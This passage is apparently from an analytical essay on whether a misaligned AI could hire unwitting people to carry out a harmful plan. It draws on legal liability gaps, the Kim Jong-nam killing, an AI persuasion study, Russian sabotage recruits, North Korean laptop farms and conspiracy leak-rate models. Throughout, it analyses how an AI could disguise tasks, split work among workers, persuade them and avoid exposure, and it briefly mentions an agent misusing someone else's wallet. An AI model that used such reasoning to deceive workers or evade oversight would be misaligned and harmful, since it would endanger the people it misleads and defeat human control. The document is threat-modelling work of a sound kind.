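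The doctrine assumes that there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. If an AI agent planned the crime by itself, there may be no guilty person, because the law doesn't regard software as a person with intentions. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and describes five scenarios. In the first, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent hires freelancers to set up an illegal pyramid scheme, which the user never wanted. In the others, a user deliberately gets an agent to commit a crime, nobody can identify the user, several users share responsibility, or several agents pass work down a chain in which each branch knows little about the rest.

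Krook asks whether each of the people involved would be criminally liable:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

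He also includes the AI agent in each scenario, which makes 20 outcomes. By his count, someone is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. His tables list one "yes", eight outcomes that depend on something, three that are "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and eight that are "no". The totals match if he counted "unlikely" as "might be liable" and "very unlikely" as "not liable".

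The tally overstates the gap. Five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario under current law. The 20 outcomes also aren't equally likely, so they don't imply that nobody would be liable for nearly half of such crimes.

This is a legal argument about whom a court could convict, not evidence that an AI could carry out such a plan. It is relevant to refusal because the risk of conviction affects how much reason workers have to ask questions. Krook suggests that courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care when an AI hires them, so that accepting a huge transfer of money without checking would count as negligence. This would give workers a reason to find out what a job is for, but it would also punish some people whom the AI had fooled.

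Krook also points out that if nobody can identify the user, the hired worker may be the only person the police can find, so the police have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible. Workers who understood this might be more careful, regardless of how the law treats innocent agents.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

The best-known case in which hired people claimed not to know what they were doing is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, on 13 February 2017. Two women attacked him with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had accepted money to take part in what they thought was a television prank, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam killing suspect freed* (2019).

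Police found the women quickly. Free Malaysia Today's *Kim Jong Nam killing* (2017) reports that officers identified both from airport camera footage. They arrested Huong two days after the killing, when she returned to the airport for a flight to Vietnam, and Aisyah early the next morning. DW's *Four N. Koreans sought in Kim Jon Nam killing* (2017) reports that six days after the killing, police announced they were looking for four North Korean men. All four had left Malaysia on the day Kim died.

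No court reached a final decision on whether the women knew. In August 2018, a High Court judge ruled that the prosecution's case was strong enough for the trial to continue. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that the prank story didn't persuade him. He inferred, partly from how the women behaved after the attack, that they and the four men had joined in a "well-planned conspiracy". The women's lawyers said that their clients were pawns and that nobody had shown they meant to kill.

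Prosecutors then dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019 without giving a reason. Euronews (2019) reports that the judge discharged her without acquitting her, so prosecutors could charge her again. It also reports that Indonesia's government credited its own lobbying. In April, Huong pleaded guilty to "causing hurt by dangerous weapons". DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) reports that she was sentenced to three years and four months, including time already served, and she left prison in May. Diplomacy seems to have mattered more than evidence about what the women believed. According to the Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer*, Malaysia's attorney-general told Indonesia that he had considered "the good relations" between the two countries.

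If the women told the truth, a cover story got two people to carry out the decisive step of a murder, which seems like the hardest kind of job to disguise. If the judge's inference was correct, they knew what they were doing and the case isn't an example of deception. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that such a disguise might work but, like the two bribery cases, poor evidence of how often it would.

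Whatever the women believed, the operation was exposed within a week. The organisers apparently didn't need it to stay secret longer, because they left the country within hours. An AI could likewise benefit from a deception that lasts only until the job is done, if that job is the last step of its plan. But if the AI still needed the same workers or accounts afterwards, an arrest two days later could ruin the plan. Unwitting workers are also unusually dangerous to an AI once they learn the truth, because they have no wish to protect it and can best show their innocence by telling the police everything they remember.

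### How persuasive is AI?

An AI that can't hide every warning sign might still talk people out of their doubts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants in total.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and gave a new rating. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Most of the human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000:

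| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. Forty-three of them came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

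The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

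This finding weakens the case for relying on workers to see through a cover story. But the participants were discussing public policy and had little reason to check what they read. A worker can check a story about a job against what they see while doing it.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' company had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and Claude by 21.3 pence.

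### From a donation to a crime

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is legal, cheap and easy to feel good about, whereas a crime could put the worker in prison or hurt someone. The donors also decided straight after the conversation, but a worker might have days to think again or ask a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues found no lasting effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Neither result shows how much of the effect would remain after a few days.

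The breakdown of the donations matters too, because preventing refusal means turning a no into a yes. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers, and a larger part of the AI's advantage came from getting donors to give more. The AI did better with political opponents, although they only had to change a rating in a survey, which didn't require them to give anything up. After talking to the AI, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

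Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the donation was a low-stakes decision and that their participants had chosen to take part in online surveys. People who wouldn't sit through a long chat with a stranger may respond differently. The experiments also didn't test how well an AI could persuade someone whose spouse says the job sounds suspicious.

Even so, a small persuasive effect could help an AI that can approach many people. Suppose 1% of people would agree to a request and 0.1% would report it. An AI that needs five workers would have to approach about 500 people, with a 61% chance that nobody reports it. If persuasion raised agreement to 2%, the AI would have to approach only about 250 people, and the chance of no report would rise to 78%. But if 2% of people would report the request, the same increase in agreement would hardly help, because the chance of no report would still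 be below 1%.

An AI with a good cover story only needs to persuade people to accept a job that looks lawful, which is much closer to asking for a donation than to asking for a crime. The experiments are therefore more worrying as evidence about workers who don't know what they are helping with than about workers who do. Persuasion can also weaken suspicions people already have, as when the AI agent's denials made Demir doubt his own warning.

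### What the job itself gives away

Workers can tell what some jobs are for however carefully the AI describes them. A courier needn't know what is in a parcel, but someone hired to break into a building will know that it is a break-in. Workers may also infer a plan from its materials, because these have few ordinary uses. Most people offered a job inside a secure site will wonder why the site's own staff aren't doing it.

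Defenders of task splitting can answer that most things have several uses and that a good story can change what an act seems to mean, as the prank story may have done in Kuala Lumpur. This works better for ordinary acts, such as buying printer paper, which need no explanation. The stranger the act, the more the story has to explain, and the more of it a worker can check by phoning the company or television channel that supposedly wants the job done.

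A client's identity is easier to hide than what the job involves. Some recruits in foreign sabotage campaigns didn't know who they were working for, but a person hired by a stranger to damage property at night can tell that it is wrong without knowing that.

### Experts notice more

A chemist may recognise the purpose of an order when a student would not. An AI could avoid this by hiring beginners and telling them exactly what to do, but they would fail more often.

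As a made-up example, suppose an expert has a 40% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, and otherwise succeeds 90% of the time. A beginner has only a 5% chance of reporting it. If the AI hires people one at a time until someone succeeds or reports the job, and failures do no other damage, it has a 57% chance of success with experts. It would do better with beginners only if more than about 7% of those who don't report the job succeed. Beginners would easily exceed that rate at assembling furniture. But in the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, about 5% of those with AI access completed the three core tasks.

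The AI could instead give an expert such a narrow piece of the work that its purpose doesn't show. Translators and accountants routinely do this sort of job without knowing about the whole project. But an expert whose usual role includes catching mistakes will want to know what the result is for, since the right answer often depends on it. If the AI refuses to explain, it loses some of the benefit of hiring an expert and may make the expert suspicious. If it invents a purpose, the answer may suit that purpose and not the real one.

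### Who puts the pieces together?

Information is easy to combine in secret. If ten people each look up one fact, the AI can assemble the answers itself, and none of the ten has to see the result. This is an advantage over a human organiser, who might need a trusted assistant to keep track of everything.

If an AI splits a physical project among many people, someone still has to receive the parts, fit them together and use the result. That person sees far more than anyone who handled a single part. The AI could give them a cover story too, but the story would have to account for everything they see. It could also divide the assembly into stages, which helps until the last stage, when what the finished object does may be obvious.

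A robot that could do the final assembly would replace the worker who sees the most of the plan. Keeping robots away from a misaligned AI could therefore matter more for this step than for any of the earlier errands, even if the robot were no faster than a person.

### Suppliers, platforms and the AI's own records

A supplier that receives three odd orders, or a hiring website that carries all of an account's job posts, may notice a pattern that no worker could see. An AI can make the pattern harder to spot by dealing with several companies, each of which sees only a part. But each extra account needs somebody's identity and a way to pay, and the companies can share information if they have a reason to.

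Websites won't catch much by searching each job post for alarming words, because a well-split task leaves none in any single post. They would have to compare posts with one another, which would also flag many innocent customers, such as wedding planners, whose orders are also parts of a larger plan.

Whoever runs the AI may be able to see much more of the plan than any worker can. The AI has to keep track of the whole plan somewhere, so if a company hosts the model and keeps its messages, one set of records may contain all the tasks that the AI split among workers. Somebody still has to read those records, and OpenAI took three months to discover that its agent had used someone else's wallet. An AI running on computers that nobody monitors would avoid being discovered this way, though it would first need to get onto them.

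### Which jobs can an AI disguise?

An AI could easily disguise ordinary errands such as deliveries, purchases of common goods, photographs of public places, and phone calls for routine information. Innocent customers ask for the same things, and the worker leaves before the result has any visible effect. Refusal is probably no safeguard for these jobs, but disguise adds little because people would seldom refuse them anyway.

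It is harder to predict whether people will refuse acts that look odd but not obviously harmful. A convincing story might persuade one person to do something that ten others would question, though it is unclear from the Kuala Lumpur case how far such deception can go. An AI that needs only one such person for a single job has a fair chance of finding one. If it needs the same job done every week, the worker has time to think about it, and the consequences may appear in the news between jobs.

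Hiding a task's purpose is least reliable for openly violent or destructive acts, expert work with few innocent uses, and putting dangerous parts together. Workers could carry out a plan made up entirely of errands without any of them seeing a reason to refuse. If the plan includes even one of these harder steps, the AI needs either a machine for that step or a worker who knows enough to refuse.

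## How have covert operations with hired strangers fared?

On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties drove to an industrial estate in east London, set fire to a warehouse and filmed the blaze. One of the burned units held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who was in touch with the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner through the messaging app Telegram, had recruited them. According to British investigators, the three did not know they were working for Russia (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*).

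Security researchers use the term "disposable agents" for untrained people whom a foreign intelligence service recruits, usually online and for money, to do a covert job. Russia's use of them in Europe is a close human comparison for an AI that hires people to do harm, because the organiser is far away, finds strangers online, pays them and often hides who the client is. The organiser also has few people of its own on the spot. *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* (Daly) quotes a researcher who counts over 600 Russian operatives expelled from EU countries since 2018. Russia denies involvement in the campaign.

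The three in London knew their work was illegal, even though they did not know who the client was. The campaign is therefore mostly evidence about people who agree to do something plainly illegal, and much less about people who think a job is innocent.

### Who took the jobs?

The fullest public record comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, and the think tank GLOBSEC. Their latest update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, vandalism, bombings and foiled plots. The researchers identified 172 people who took part, about 95% of whom had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence.

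Nearly all of the 172 did it for money. Only 26 were clearly pro-Kremlin, and most of those were also willing to take payment. Around half of the 172 travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those who travelled received only a few hundred euros.

Recruits typically started with a simple task for very little money, then moved on to bigger tasks for more pay. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*, a Latvian report, describes an Estonian court case in which a Moldovan man first had to set fire to a village shop as a test. He then attacked a Ukrainian restaurant in Tallinn with his cousin, who did not know that Russian intelligence was involved. A test like this shows an organiser that a recruit will commit a crime, but it is a poorer guide to competence. An Associated Press (AP) investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one of the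 attackers ran from the restaurant with his arm on fire. Police later caught both men in Italy.

Roughly 90% of the recruits acted with at least one other person. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) analysed a separate dataset of 145 agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. Organisers apparently prefer to reuse recruits who have already done a job.

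### How many plots succeeded?

The original report, ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, counted 89 successful and 21 foiled operations among the first 110 incidents, a success rate of 81%, according to Vlasenko (2025), *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*. The report warned that the real number of foiled plots was probably much higher, because intelligence services don't always disclose them. The update doesn't divide its 151 incidents into successes and failures.

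This rate also depends on a generous definition of success. The two categories add up to 110, so there is no separate category for attacks that went ahead but achieved little. AP found that most of the known sabotage caused minimal damage.

European security services, however, told the Financial Times that they had prevented more attacks than had succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* (2026). If that is true and there were 89 successes, the services must have stopped at least 90 plots, including at least 69 that the researchers didn't know about, and the success rate would be below 50%. But the statement and the dataset may not cover the same period or count the same things, and security services have an interest in looking effective. Some of the plots they prevented might also have failed anyway.

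One operation in Lithuania shows how such jobs go wrong. In September 2024, organisers targeted a company that made radio-monitoring equipment for Ukraine, with about €1.5 million of it in store. RTVE's *De Telegram al sabotaje* (2026), part of an investigation by European public broadcasters, sets out what Lithuanian investigators believe happened:

1. Two people scouted the site on separate visits.
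2. Two men came to start a fire, saw a police car and fled. Police in Latvia arrested them.
3. Five days after that attempt, another pair started a fire, but it did not cause the damage they expected. They left the country thinking it had worked.
4. A woman arrived the next day to check the result, and police arrested her before she could leave.

The organisers replaced a failed crew in five days, so losing recruits barely slowed them down. But they used seven people and still didn't destroy the equipment. The second pair believed the job was done, but the organisers couldn't rely on that, which is a problem for anyone who directs physical work from a distance. Six of the accused are now on trial.

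Recruits also ignored instructions. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) relays a BBC report that Earl's £9,000 fee for the London fire was cut because he hadn't waited for final confirmation. OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024) quotes Richard Moore, then head of the British intelligence service MI6, who called criminals working for cash unreliable and not particularly professional. It also quotes an Estonian security expert who described mass recruitment online as "trash fishing", meaning that it rarely works but costs almost nothing to try.

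### Did Russia give up on strangers?

In May 2026, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) reported that Russia was moving from one-time recruits towards more professional networks, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*. The agency said that in 2023, Russian services had relied mainly on people recruited ad hoc over the internet. In 2024 and 2025, they put more effort into sabotage cells built on organised crime. They preferred people with experience as soldiers, police officers or mercenaries, and they trained more agents in Russia.

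The obvious explanation for Russia's move to trained agents is that untrained strangers weren't good enough. Russia knows better than any outsider how its recruits performed, and it would have had little reason to pay for training, which costs far more than sending messages on Telegram, if they had done well. The recruits were also getting caught. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as it had opened from 1991 to 2023, and 62 people had been arrested.

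But Russia may also have wanted harder jobs done. ABW believes that Russian services now accept that their operations may kill people. In November 2025, saboteurs blew up part of a Polish railway line that carried supplies to Ukraine, a job that takes more skill than painting graffiti. Russia may have changed personnel because its targets changed, even if the earlier recruits had done everything it expected.

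Russia is still recruiting strangers on a large scale over the internet, according to comments by ABW's head, Rafał Syrysko, relayed in UNN's *Russia scales up sabotage in Europe using "cheap agents"*. In an interview reported by TVP Info, he suggests that the many small attacks are partly meant to overload Polish counterintelligence and distract it from more serious operations. In October 2026, Sahuquillo described recruitment through social media as a growing part of Russia's methods. Russia seems to be using the professional cells alongside its cheap recruits more than in place of them.

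ICCT's 95% figure can't settle the question, because a veteran arms smuggler, like a student, may have no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Of the 172 people in ICCT's dataset, 44 had criminal records.

The shift is therefore decent evidence that untrained strangers are a poor choice for difficult sabotage. Russia replaced the amateurs with better-qualified people, so the shift isn't evidence that such work needs robots. An AI could try to do the same, but experienced criminals tend to work with people they already know, and the AI would have nowhere to train anyone in person.

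### The cases missing from the data

All these figures have a selection problem. They describe cases that somebody discovered, linked to Russia and made public, and these may differ from the rest. Missing cases can make the success rate in the data too high or too low:

| Missing case | Why nobody counts it | Effect on the success rate in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop a plot and keep it secret | Publicity could reveal how they learned of it | Too high |
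| A recruit takes the job but never does it | Nothing happens | Too high |
| A fire passes for an accident or an ordinary crime | Nobody looks for a foreign client | Too low |
| Somebody photographs a site unnoticed | There is no damage to investigate | Too low |

The London fire could easily have been in the third row of the table. AP reports that a trainee detective flagged the fire after realising that Ukrainians owned the business and that the warehouse held communications devices used by the military.

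These omissions can change the success rate a great deal. If the 89 known successes were the only ones, but only one foiled plot in ten became public, there would have been 210 foiled plots and the success rate would be 30% instead of 81%. If another 200 jobs had also succeeded unnoticed, the rate would be 58%. We have no good way to choose between these rates.

Germany gives some idea of how many operations ICCT's count could be missing. ICCT attributes 15 incidents there to Russia over four years, while German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified the perpetrators. The 320 include repeated sightings of unidentified drones near airports and military sites (The Moscow Times, 2026). Some of those drones may have had nothing to do with Russia or sabotage. The true number of Russian operations in Germany that year could be close to ICCT's count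 or many times higher.

Cases also come to light late. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its update, 29 predated the second half of 2025, and 20 of those were from 2024. A fall in the latest figures may therefore only reflect unfinished investigations.

The dataset probably also overstates the share of amateurs among the people Russia uses, because trained agents should be better at avoiding identification. The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that the word "disposable" makes this distortion worse by drawing attention away from recruits who remain undetected and are moving on to more complex tasks. That is difficult to test because nobody can interview the undetected recruits, but Schuurman's finding that many known agents worked repeatedly is consistent with it.

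### Does an arrest expose the organiser?

An arrested recruit may know very little about who ordered the job. In June 2024, a Colombian man set fire to several buses in Prague for $3,000, and a Czech court later sentenced him to eight years in prison. RTVE reports that the Czech prosecutor acknowledged investigators still could not document a direct link between the arsonist and Russia. The broadcasters identify a man who lives in St Petersburg as a recruiter in the wider network. He hired at least a dozen agents across four EU countries in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs*.

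However, the broadcasters were able to name him, so a chain of middlemen doesn't guarantee anonymity. Journalists at VSquare say they identified the coordinators and clients in Russia behind a 2024 plot to send explosive parcels. Schuurman found that the networks were strongly hierarchical, with handlers and intermediaries between intelligence officers and recruits, but that careless security sometimes exposed a direct link. Notes from Poland (2026) reports that Polish prosecutors have charged a Russian man whom they accuse of coordinating at least 30 operatives.

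Investigators can therefore often work their way up the chain, given enough time. They have more trouble arresting the person at the top, who may be in Russia.

### Laptops in Arizona

Sabotage attracts attention, so it is a hard test of whether hired people can keep an operation secret. North Korea has used people in the United States for much less conspicuous work.

North Korean programmers take remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed American identities. The companies send each new employee a laptop, so the programmers need somebody at an American address to receive it, keep it there and let them connect to it from abroad. Christina Chapman did this at her home in Arizona. *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (Schneier, 2025) cites court documents that date her work from October 2020 to October 2023.

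The scale was remarkable for one person's house. IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the official announcement, gives these figures:

- 309 American companies and two foreign ones were defrauded.
- The scheme used 68 stolen identities.
- It brought in more than $17 million.
- Chapman sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad.
- Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home.

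She was sentenced to 102 months in prison. According to Fortune (2025), she had charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, about 1% of what the scheme earned.

Gerut (2025) reports that Chapman claimed to have helped unwittingly. That may have been true at first, but she pleaded guilty, and according to the announcement, she forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities had been stolen. By then she must have known something was wrong.

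The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes another operation that lasted for years, from about 2021 to October 2024. It deceived more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million in revenue. One of the two men sentenced managed at least five others who hosted laptops. The programmers also obtained restricted technical data from a defence contractor. The two men went to prison, but eight other defendants were still at large in April 2026.

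These operations probably lasted so long because nobody had an obvious reason to complain. A warehouse owner notices a fire at once, but the companies that hired remote programmers were getting the work they paid for. The helpers' physical work was also ordinary, mostly receiving parcels and keeping computers switched on. The US government warned companies about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, but agents didn't search Chapman's home until 17 months later. The announcement doesn't say whether a bank, an employer or something else led them to her.

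The North Koreans also depended on Chapman for three years. She attached a note to each laptop naming the company and identity it belonged to, so when agents entered her house, they found evidence of much of the operation.

This scheme lasted three years before investigators found it, but here too the known cases may not be typical. Others may have run for longer without anyone noticing, while schemes that failed in their first month would be unlikely to make the news.

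For an AI, the laptop case may be a better model than the arson campaign. An AI that can write software could do the programmers' part and would need a person only for the American address and the bank account. The job would also pay the helper's wages, so the AI would not need another source of money. The AI would still have to pass as a real employee, and some employers check more carefully than others. The North Koreans also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, generally without success.

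### How an AI's position differs

A Russian intelligence officer can live safely in Russia after European police have identified him. He may never travel to Europe again, but he can recruit another crew the next day. An AI that is identified is not safe in this way if its developers can switch it off or cut its access to money and messages. It would be similarly safe only if it ran on computers that nobody hostile to it could reach. Until then, an arrest that would lose Russia one recruit could end the AI's whole plan.

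A state can also benefit from a failed attack. Marta Tuul, a spokeswoman for Estonia's security service, told OCCRP that it is enough for society to panic and doubt that the state is working, regardless of how much property is destroyed. After the railway explosion in November 2025, which hurt nobody, Poland sent 10,000 troops to protect infrastructure. RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) quotes the researcher Kinga Redlowska, who argues that failed attacks still create fear and use up security resources.

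An AI that needs a particular machine built or a particular door opened gains nothing from a failed attempt, and the failure alerts people, which makes the next attempt harder. If it only wanted to cause disorder or distract the police, it could benefit from failure as Russia does. But for most plans with several steps that depend on one another, even the lowest success rates above probably overstate the AI's chances.

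Russia also has ways of recruiting that an AI lacks. Wagner's recruiters had years of practice and a large online audience before they turned to sabotage. ICCT found that some Ukrainian refugees heard from prewar acquaintances who now worked for Russian military intelligence. It also describes criminals whose names disappeared from Russian wanted lists before they appeared in Europe as saboteurs. This suggests that a state can offer some recruits their freedom, which is worth more to them than a few hundred euros.

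The comparison may underestimate an AI as a recruiter, since it could give every applicant as much time as they wanted, in any language, and plan each job in detail. The recruiter whom OCCRP's undercover reporters contacted was brusque and expected the recruit to come up with his own targets. But Russia can approach hundreds of people badly because a few reports to the police do it little harm, whereas an AI that depended on secrecy could not risk those reports.

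## Do payments and the number of people give an operation away?

Russia can carry on after a recruit goes to the police, but one such report could end a misaligned AI's plan. The risk of a leak depends on how many people know about the operation, how long they know about it, and how likely each is to give it away.

### The simple leak model

Suppose each of N people exposes an operation at a rate of p a year, independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps quiet for t years is e^(−pt). The chance that all N do is that number multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−pNt), so the chance of exposure is

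1 − e^(−pNt)

The answer depends enormously on p:

| | 4.09 in a million a year | 245 in a million | 1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, six months | 0.001% | 0.06% | 2.5% | 39% |
| 100 people, one year | 0.04% | 2.4% | 63% | practically certain |
| 10,000 people, two years | 8% | 99% | practically certain | practically certain |

The first two rates come from a published estimate, and the other two are assumptions.

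The chance of exposure depends only on the product of N and t, the number of person-years. In the earlier crate example, 1,000 people finished 100,000 jobs in about eight days, which is about 22 person-years. If they all knew a guilty secret about the crates and each leaked it at a rate of 1% a year, the chance of exposure would be 20%, the same as for 22 people working for a year.

In practice the crowd is riskier, because some people will report a job as soon as they learn what it is, however short it is. If each person also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing that, the risk rises to 70% for the 1,000 people but only to 21% for the 22. An AI that hires more people to make up for slowness is therefore more likely to be discovered.

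### Where does four in a million come from?

The best-known estimate of p is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out by now. To find a realistic leak rate, he used three secrets that did come out:

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
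| The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. In the simple model, this makes p at least 0.69 divided by the number of person-years. For PRISM, with 180,000 person-years, that minimum is 3.9 in a million. Grimes's own formula, which is slightly different, gives 4.09 in a million and also reproduces his figures for the other two rates.

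His formula replaces pN with 1 − (1 − p)^N. The two are nearly equal for small groups, but his version can never exceed one leak a year, however many people are involved. For the 411,000 people he assigns to a moon hoax, exposure becomes 95% likely after 3.68 years, compared with 1.8 years in the simple model.

The limit also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same rate but counted in weeks, which changes the limit to one leak a week. He found that a secret among 886,640 drug-company employees would have an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks. Counting in years instead raises that to about 37 weeks.

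The original paper's graphs also wrongly showed that the chance a secret had come out fell as the people who knew it died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations for groups that change in size. His estimates of p and his conclusions about groups of constant size stayed the same.

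### Is the estimate any good?

The headcounts are the biggest problem with Grimes's method. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins thinks the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 30, the method gives a rate of 0.4% a year, a thousand times higher. Counting only the FBI's 28 hair analysts instead of 500 staff raises the rate in the FBI case to 0.44%.

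Grimes deliberately used high headcounts to estimate the leak rate. This makes the rate low, which favours the conspirators, so his argument is stronger if the hoaxes would still be exposed. He also counts every NASA employee as part of the moon hoax, so the two overcounts partly cancel. An AI that hires five people, all aware of what they are doing, has no such overcount in its headcount, so a leak rate of four in a million is probably much too low for it.

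Hagen (2022) stresses in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If, for every programme like PRISM, nine similar ones stayed secret for the same six years, the true rate would be about a seventh of the estimate. If there were 99 others, it would be about a seventieth. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks his cautious headcounts outweigh it. He may be right, but three cases aren't enough to tell.

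Hagen also relays an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. They were insiders who came across it, so the number of people who could expose an operation may have little to do with the number who carry it out. An AI's hired worker might have no colleagues, but a spouse or landlord could still notice something.

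In two of the cases, somebody had also disclosed the facts long before anyone acted. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his FBI superiors about bad forensics, and they ignored him. Researchers published the Tuskegee results in medical journals. Grimes's p is therefore a rate of leaks that led to action, and people may talk far more often than that.

*Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a paper on the difficulty of whistleblowing, treats leaking as a choice. In the paper, a potential whistleblower leaks only if she expects to gain by it, which depends on whether a reporter trusts her, which side the public takes and how well she is protected from retaliation. On this view, p, the chance that a person leaks, varies with circumstances rather than being a fixed human trait. A worker may say nothing if she thinks nobody would believe a story about a scheming AI, but may call the police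 after seeing a similar case on the news.

That news would reach all the workers at once, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. With 50 workers and a leak rate of 1% per worker per year, the simple model gives a 39% chance of exposure within a year. But suppose the cover story holds in nine operations out of ten and nobody talks, while in the tenth it fails and the leak rate is 10%. The average leak rate is still 1%, but the chance of exposure is only about 10%. Dependence can also raise the chance of exposure if one worker's doubts spread to the others.

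Ross (2022) notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's can't rule out small conspiracies that never need to add members. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their aim. Both points apply to an AI that needs a few people for a few months.

### The Manhattan Project

One way to keep a secret among many people is to give each person only the information their job requires. This is called compartmentalisation, and it is task splitting on the scale of an organisation. The classic example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

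Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that the project had 125,310 workers at its peak and estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at the Hanford site, and everyone who left still knew whatever they had learned about the project.

Manhattan Project workers were usually told little about what they were working on. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists knew the real aim. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on, the answer was "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Security badges showed each employee's clearance. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists wore white ones, according to the museum.

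People still talked about the atomic bomb project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) summarises its official history, which counts over 1,500 investigations of leaks or "loose talk" since September 1943, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* describes a secretary who wrote to her uncle that the war would end soon after "the product" was finished, then left the letter on a bus. Investigators also traced sermons about the power of uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

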